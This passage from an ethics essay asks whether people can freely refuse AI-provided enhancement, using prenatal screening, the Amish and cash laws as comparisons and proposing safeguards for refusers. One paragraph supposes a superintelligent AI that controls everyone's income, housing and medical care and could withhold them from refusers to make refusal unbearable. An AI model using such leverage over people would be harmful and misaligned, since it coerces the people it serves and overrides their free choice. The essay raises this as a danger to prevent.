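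Prenatal screening for Down syndrome is closer to enhancement, because it is a medical choice that becomes normal in some places and not in others. In 2014 Neeltje Crombag and colleagues compared three countries that offered much the same test. About 90 percent of pregnant women took it in Denmark, 61 percent in England and 26 percent in the Netherlands, where many had to pay for it and midwives stressed the right not to know. Sarah Zhang reported in *The Atlantic* that more than 95 percent of women in Denmark whose fetus is diagnosed with Down syndrome end the pregnancy, and that only 18 children with the condition were born there in 2019.

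Danish parents can still decline prenatal testing for Down syndrome, and no law penalises them, but they may face blame. In a study Theresa Marteau and Harriet Drake published in 1995, people in Britain, Germany and Portugal, including health professionals, blamed an imaginary mother of a child with Down syndrome more if she had declined testing than if nobody had offered it. But a society can choose to keep supporting a minority that is shrinking because of screening. Over roughly the decades in which screening spread, the life expectancy of Americans with Down syndrome rose from about 25 years to about 60, mainly because doctors became more willing to treat their heart defects and other illnesses.

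### If nobody had to compete for a living

A defender of the default could reply that a superintelligent AI would replace the economy all this assumes. If machines produced plenty for everyone, an unenhanced woman wouldn't need to win a job. The AI could also keep a clinic open for ten patients as easily as for ten million. In the model, abundance might reduce *k* from 9 to 5, and the enhanced share would settle at 20 percent instead of 100.

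Sparrow accepts that a post-scarcity society might escape the rat race, but he doubts that wealth alone would be enough. He argues that once people's basic needs are met, they care as much about their relative position as about their absolute wealth, though he acknowledges that researchers still dispute how income affects happiness. He also doubts that morally enhanced people would look after everyone else, partly because competition would stop only if nearly everyone were morally enhanced.

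Losing status is a smaller worry than going hungry, though. A person can live well without admiration, and people who refused enhancement could admire each other if they lived together. On Olsaretti's account, losing food or shelter would be bad enough to make accepting enhancement non-voluntary, but losing status seldom would be.

The greater danger is that abundance could make everyone dependent on whoever distributes it. Today, someone who loses a state benefit may still have wages. If the AI supplied everybody's income, housing and medical care, it could make refusal unbearable by withholding them from refusers, who would have no other source. The reply works only if people receive these things whether or not they accept enhancement.

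### What a real exit would need

Refusal is likely to remain a real option only if essential services keep working for unenhanced people, nobody adds penalties to the natural disadvantages of refusing, people have a way to change their minds, and refusers can live as a community.

| | Services | Added penalties | Way back | Community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish | Provide many of their own | Fines in New York | Members can leave, but few outsiders join | Yes |
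| People without smartphones or cards | Some laws protect cash | Mostly inconvenience | Easy | Rarely |
| Parents who decline screening | Continue | None in law, but some blame | Short, since pregnancy sets a deadline | Rarely |
| Rakić and Ćirković's refusers | Left largely to their own communities | Severe | None described | Yes |

The laws on cash, which let shops take cards as long as they also accept cash, are a useful model for services. An AI could similarly maintain slower timetables, ordinary schools and medicine for ageing bodies for people who refuse enhancement. These services would get more expensive per person as fewer people refused, so they should have a guarantee before the default begins, while many people still expect to need them.

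Penalties for refusing enhancement are easier to prevent when a government imposes them than when they result from private choices. The AI could refuse to tell employers who was enhanced, and the law could forbid employers to ask unless the job required it. But an employer could still notice who worked faster, and no law can stop neighbours from disapproving. A ban on penalties can therefore prevent deliberate pressure to enhance, but not all pressure.

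People who refuse enhancement should be able to accept it later, having lost only time, and people who accept it under pressure should be able to stop. If the AI can't offer both options for cognitive enhancement, it has even more reason to keep the disadvantages of refusing small.

Rakić and Ćirković mention the Amish of Pennsylvania as a present-day example of the communities that refusers could form. The comparison weakens their argument, because Amish people who work for themselves or each other can stop paying for the benefits they give up, whereas people who refused moral enhancement would lose benefits and pay more tax.

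A community's right to refuse enhancement also needs limits, because parents would be refusing for their children. A child raised among refusers could still accept the ageing treatment at eighteen. But if a cognitive change worked only on a young brain, as Sparrow thinks some implants might, eighteen would be too late, and the parents' refusal would be as permanent as the AI's treatment. The community's right should therefore include each member's right to leave, with enough education and money to live elsewhere.
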